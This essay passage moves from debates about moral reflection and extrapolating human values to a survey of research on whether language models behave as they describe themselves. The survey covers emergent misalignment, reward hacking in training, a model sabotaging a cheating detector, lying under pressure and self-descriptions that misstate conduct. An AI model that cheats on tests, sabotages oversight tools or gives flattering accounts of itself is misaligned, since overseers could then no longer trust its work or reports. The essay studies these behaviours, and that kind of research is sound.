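The judges began close together, and each has become more consistent, but now they disagree completely. Nobody knows whether people reflect like this. If each judge instead moved halfway towards 0.7 in every round, they would end up agreeing. Something would have to draw them both towards 0.7, such as a moral truth they can both discover or a human nature they share. People who expect reflection to lead to agreement are relying on such a shared influence.

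Reflection has corrected some people's moral views but not others'. It turned Wilfred Owen against the idea that dying for one's country is glorious, but it left Jonathan Edwards content that the wicked suffer in hell. Edwards's view may have rested on a factual mistake, since he would have had to rethink it if he had learned that there is no God. But someone could drop the theology and still believe that the wicked deserve to suffer forever, just as Raz's racist appeals to purity after losing the argument about strife.

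David Althaus, who studies what might cause a great deal of suffering in the future, worries about fanatics for this reason. A fanatic may endorse his cruelty and see any remaining pity as a weakness to overcome. If a machine made him more the person he wished he were, it would make him crueller. He may also object to how the machine extrapolates him. Yudkowsky wants it to extrapolate people as they would want it to, and a man who thinks doubt is a sin would want a version of himself that never doubts.

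Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that fanatics usually believe a great many false things, both about God and about their enemies' plans. Many also live among people who punish dissent, so we have rarely seen what they would think in better conditions. Some people have left violent movements after getting to know members of the group they hated. That supports the defenders, though people who leave a movement may differ from those who stay.

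The worry extends beyond fanatics. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argues that researchers who put their hopes in reflection are generalising from people like themselves. Moral philosophers suspect that they are confused about morality and want to find out what is right, but Dai doubts that most people see it this way. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he suggests that much of human morality comes from competition for status, which people gain by showing that they are virtuous by their group's standards. If so, thinking longer and faster might only make people better at competing, and groups have sometimes competed to be the most severe.

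One could reply that people would learn about their own desire for status. A man who discovered that he had denounced his neighbours mainly to win applause might be ashamed of it. But people also win applause for opposing cruelty. If learning where a belief came from is a reason to give it up, he may have to give up some of his better beliefs too. To tell which beliefs are worth keeping, he would have to rely on values he already has.

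### Believing that people are good deep down

Many of us nevertheless feel confident that people would turn out well if they could think clearly. Psychologists have found that people similarly tend to believe that everyone's *true self*, meaning who a person really is deep down, is morally good. When a bad man reforms, they say that his true self has come out, but they are less inclined to say so when a good man goes bad.

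In a 2018 study, Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested whether belief in a good true self is just optimism about people. In their first experiment, Americans who scored high on misanthropy, meaning a low opinion of people in general, also tended to hold this belief. In a second experiment, the researchers found the belief to a similar degree in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

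If even people who think badly of humanity hold this belief, it doesn't seem to depend much on how they think people behave, though it could still be true. Our confidence that reflection would bring out the best in people may come from the same habit of thought. If so, that confidence gives us little reason to expect that it would, and the proposal may look safer than it is.

People also seem to use their own values to decide what somebody's true self is. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that, when judging a man who is attracted to other men but believes that this is wrong, liberals were more inclined to see the attraction as his true self, and conservatives the belief. If each group also expects reflection to bring the other round to its own values, both could agree to build a machine that acts on what everyone would want after thinking it over.

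An agreement like that has some value, since it may stop the two groups from fighting over whose current opinions the machine should serve. Yudkowsky wanted a proposal that would not give people a reason to fight. The conflict would come later, if one group discovered what the machine had concluded.

He also proposed that the machine act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and that preventing an action require less agreement than causing one. So a small number of fanatics could not make the machine torture anyone, and their victims' wishes would count against the torture. These rules give weaker protection when those who would suffer have no say, as might happen to animals, or when they are few and almost everyone else wants them to suffer.

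Defenders can also argue that the alternative, a machine that keeps to the values people hold today, would preserve today's mistakes. We have no reason to think that ours is the first generation without any. A machine built that way in Sumer would have protected slavery. Extrapolation might have protected it too, but it would at least have given the slaves' wishes some weight, and it might have corrected the lord's false beliefs.

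Yudkowsky considered letting one person, whom he called the Last Judge, look at the likely outcome before the machine acted on it. The judge could refuse the outcome but not change it. A kind judge could stop a monstrous result, but any judge could also refuse a good result that looks monstrous, as the abolition of slavery might have looked to the Sumerian lord. Whoever appoints the judge also has to decide whose conscience to trust.

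## Whether trained models act as they describe themselves

Companies train language models on text that people wrote and on replies that people approved of. A model could learn from this to treat people well, or to describe itself as treating people well. The description is probably easier to learn, since it fits in a paragraph, while good conduct has to hold up in thousands of situations. Researchers can find out which a model has learned by comparing its answers about itself with its behaviour, without settling whether it has a self in any deeper sense.

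### Choices on paper

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra tested seven models on 56 values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. The models rated how far they agreed with each value. In a separate task, they chose between two first-person descriptions of behaviour, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

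The two answers conflicted in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 fell in between. The models agreed with most values, and two sets of mostly positive answers will often match by chance, so Shen and colleagues also measured how closely the values a model rejected matched the values it chose against. On their score, 1 is a perfect match and guessing gives about 0.3. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest, at 0.18. In nearly all of its conflicts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then picked the behaviour that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 more often endorsed a value and picked the behaviour that went against it.

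Some of these conflicts may come from the descriptions. In one example, a model that endorsed loyalty chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, rather than support them in every instance. Many loyal people would do the same. The models also only picked a sentence, a limitation this test shares with the dilemmas in which Huang and colleagues found a weak match between stated and chosen values.

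### What models do with tools

Newer tests let models act. *AgentHabit* (2026), by Song, Yang and colleagues, gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks based on the kinds of request people make to Claude. The models could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions. Another model then classified their behaviour on 23 points, including whether they asked questions before answering and how they dealt with their own mistakes.

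Fourteen of the models also answered multiple-choice questions about how they usually behave. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the points covered, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers matched most often (69.6%) and Claude Haiku 4.5's least often (34.8%). Most of the points concern working style, where a wrong answer doesn't make the model look better.

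*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), by Blandfort and Pawar, covers conduct that matters more, such as lying under pressure, cheating on tests and breaking a company's policy while serving its customers. They tested six smaller models along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each model to estimate how often it would misbehave in various situations, then checked whether it misbehaved more often in those where its estimates were higher.

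The models also answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has information specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour (r) |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
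| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The same test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it at least as well. The larger models did not clearly do better than the smaller ones. The first figure is so low partly because some models denied everything, and a prediction that never varied scored zero. For example, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, whatever the subject. On some tests the models behaved so similarly that each had little to know about itself in particular. But they differed a great deal on the tests of company policy,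 and their self-predictions were poor there too.

The models' estimates for themselves differed in one respect from their estimates for AI agents in general. They were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the six tests where a high rate is harmful. This looks like the better-than-average effect in people. Here the researchers could check the estimates against conduct, and the models misbehaved more than they had predicted.

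A gap between a model's description and its conduct can have causes other than flattery. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a simple grid of squares and walls. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction anyway. Misreporting a wall would have brought no benefit, so the model seems to have failed to use its own report.

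In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) instructed four web agents to shop, book and search according to particular values or preferences. The instructions usually worked, but discounts and advertisements often overrode them, and the agents then produced rationalisations for their choices. Because the researchers assigned these values, the result doesn't show how firmly a model keeps to the values it acquired in training.

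### Describing a trained tendency

Models sometimes describe themselves correctly. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models by training them further on narrow sets of examples. One set contained only choices between gambles, always in favour of the riskier one, and never described the choices as risky. Models trained on this set then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code reported that their code was insecure.

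Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with smaller open models. Gemma 2, trained on gambles, described its new tendency correctly in all of its answers. Qwen 2.5 Coder, trained on insecure code, did so in 82% to 85% of its answers. In a third experiment, another version of Gemma 2 learned to manoeuvre its partner into saying a secret word, and it revealed the word in 56% to 72% of its answers.

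These results may require less self-knowledge than they seem to. Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. If training pushes a model towards the idea of risk, the model will choose risky gambles and also answer "risk" to one of their questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", without using any information about how it gambles. The patterns for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated, so the models had not learned a general ability to observe themselves.

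Researchers have also tried to train self-knowledge directly. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues reported in *Looking Inward* that models trained to predict their own answers predicted them better than other models trained on the same data, and concluded that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar dispute how broadly this applies. When they trained four models on records of their own conduct, the models became better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but not broadly better at predicting their other behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour, so each model's self-description was partly of how it had behaved before.

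### One bad habit and many

Betley and colleagues found that models trained to insert security flaws into programs without telling the user also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. This spread from one narrow bad behaviour to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on wrong trivia answers and on reckless financial advice.

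One hypothesis is that the model has learned what kind of character it is. A model first trains on enormous amounts of text and learns to imitate many kinds of people. Later training settles it on one, the helpful assistant. Training on examples of secretly insecure code is evidence that the assistant is a different kind of person, one who would sabotage a stranger's program and so might do other bad things.

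A simple calculation shows how quickly such evidence could build up. Suppose the odds that the character is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious character is 10% more likely than an honest one to write each training example. After 100 examples, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and favour malice by nearly 14 to 1. If the user instead asks for insecure code to show a class, an honest character is just as likely to write it, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. Nobody thinks a model literally does this calculation, but Betley and colleagues found the pattern it predicts. When the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, training on the same code produced almost no misalignment on their standard questions.

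The hypothesis has to explain why the model adopts a malicious character when a mistaken one would also fit the examples. Benjamin Rush, for instance, gave bad medical advice in good faith. One possible answer is that the model already learned the correct medical facts in its initial training, and someone who recommends a treatment knowing that it kills is more like a poisoner than a well-meaning doctor like Rush.

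### Whether the model knows it has changed

A model that has taken on a malicious character might describe itself as malicious. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the more harmful models tended to rate themselves as more harmful (a rank correlation of 0.79).

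Vaugrante and colleagues compared very different models with each other, while Blandfort and Pawar asked each model in which situations it would behave worse. Their findings seem to conflict, but both could hold, because a model may know that it has come to behave badly and still be unable to predict when it will.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions can also fail completely to match their behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material and asked each resulting model whether a description of a clearly aligned AI system or one of a clearly misaligned system fitted it better. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

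| Training material | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, medical or sports advice | 96% to 100% | 87% to 93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three models did harm and described themselves as good. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful. On a graded scale, the three models rated themselves somewhat worse than the original Qwen (0.28 to 0.41, against 0.04), so making them choose between two extremes exaggerates how good they claimed to be. But that format can't explain why the legal model described itself so differently from the medical one, when both were about equally harmful.

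A model's self-descriptions can't test the character hypothesis if its confession and its denial both count as signs of a bad character. A defender of the hypothesis could explain the denials by saying that these models have taken on a deceitful character, which would claim to be good. That explanation fits insecure code, where the harm is hidden from the user. In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment followed almost unrelated patterns, which suggests that fine-tuning can change one while leaving the other largely unchanged.

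### Other explanations

Losing earlier safety training could explain why a model trained on bad examples helps with harmful requests, but not why it praises Nazis unprompted. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models helped with such requests more often, yet showed much less of the unrelated misbehaviour.

A more serious rival explanation is that the model learns several habits, each tied to a context, rather than a single character. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were poisoned fish recipes and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to their usual questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

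They got a similar result by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas". This is consistent with part of the character hypothesis, because the behaviour in the fishing-trip example still goes far beyond poisoned recipes, but not with the idea that the model has a single character that a few questions could reveal.

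The effects of training also don't always spread to a model's wider behaviour. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on records of Claude Opus 5 at work, hoping that it would pick up Opus's habits, but its behaviour became hardly any more like Opus's. Working habits may be weaker evidence of character than sabotage is, or harmful behaviour may be easier to pass on than diligence.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

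In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which reported emergent misalignment in training much like what a company uses for its own models. They gave an experimental model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by making a program exit in a way that the test counted as success. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers had it work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

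They then added a line to the training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded act was the same in both cases, so the drop is good evidence that the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour depends on what cheating implies about whoever does it.

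Dubiński and colleagues found that the protection can be incomplete. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong trivia answers while instructing it to do so. The trained model behaved well without the instruction, but when they included the instruction again and asked unrelated questions, about 12% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was about 22% when the training examples came from another model. Anthropic's method, in which a model learns from its own attempts, is closer to the 12% case, so Anthropic's result may hold up better than the 22% figure suggests.

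The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed something similar about people in the 1960s. According to his self-perception theory, people partly infer their attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances, especially when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. They are then in much the same position as an outside observer.

Bem applied the theory to an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students did an hour of dull tasks and then accepted either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on average, and those paid $20 rated them −0.05. Bem argued that $20 is enough to explain the lie, while someone who praises a task for $1 probably liked it. When he described the experiment to people who had not taken part, their guesses about the students' attitudes were close to what the students had reported.

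Anthropic's extra line serves the same function as the $20, because it gives a reason for cheating that implies nothing bad about the cheater. Blandfort and Pawar's results also fit Bem's point about observers. When they showed models a record of their own conduct, a different model with the same record predicted those models' behaviour better than the models themselves did.

But Bem was explaining how people form an opinion of themselves after acting. Fine-tuning adjusts a model directly, without requiring it to review what it did. The Qwen models that did harm and called themselves aligned apparently learned the behavior without acquiring a matching self-image. Even for people, Bem's theory has a rival. Festinger thought the students who received $1 changed their minds because lying for so little made them uncomfortable, and later experiments suggest that discomfort plays a part when people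 act against firm views.

### The argument in Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because training a model on narrow behaviour can broadly affect how the model understands itself. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, even when this does not help the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person, and apply that lesson elsewhere.

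The experiments on emergent misalignment support this only loosely, because they used sabotage and dangerous advice, which imply far more about a character than an unnecessary referral does. But a company trains a model on many examples, so a slight hint in each could add up, as in the calculation about malicious characters. The inoculation results suggest another remedy, which is to keep the rule and explain it. A counsellor who refers every client because the clinic requires it need not conclude that she is a coward. The constitution explains most of what it asks for, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons.

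The argument assumes that a model that thinks of itself as good will behave better. In people, moral identity predicts conduct only weakly, and some people have done terrible things while sure that they were decent. A model that has learned to think of itself as caring might see its own mistakes as caring acts, and its developers might be reassured enough by that self-description to stop checking how it behaves.

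### Telling a sound self-image from a flattering one

An accurate self-image should include faults. If a model predicts where it will fail and tests then find failures there, its self-description has some value. The prediction should also be more accurate than the model's prediction about AI agents in general, which was not the case for the models Blandfort and Pawar tested. Evaluators could also compare how often a model claims to admit mistakes with how often it admits ones the user hasn't noticed.

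A model's self-description should also change when its conduct changes, and by a similar amount. In Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia experiment, retraining on correct answers lowered the models' average rating of their own harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a model whose self-rating improves this much more than its behaviour has mostly learned to describe itself as less harmful. The smaller versions accounted for most of the gap.

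These checks would lose their value if a company trained its models to pass them. Rewarding a model for describing itself as honest teaches it to give that description, whether or not it becomes more honest. Conduct is harder to fake, provided the tests include the contexts where bad habits might appear, which for the recipe model meant questions about fishing.

None of this shows whether a model's self-image affects its behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to change the self-image and see whether the behaviour changes. Weckauff and colleagues came close when they trained models to claim consciousness before training them on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but they were hardly any more harmful. To test the constitution's argument directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to follow a self-protective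 rule and another to use its judgement in the same conversations. They would then give both copies unrelated work with tools, where nobody asks about their character, and count how often each puts itself ahead of the user.
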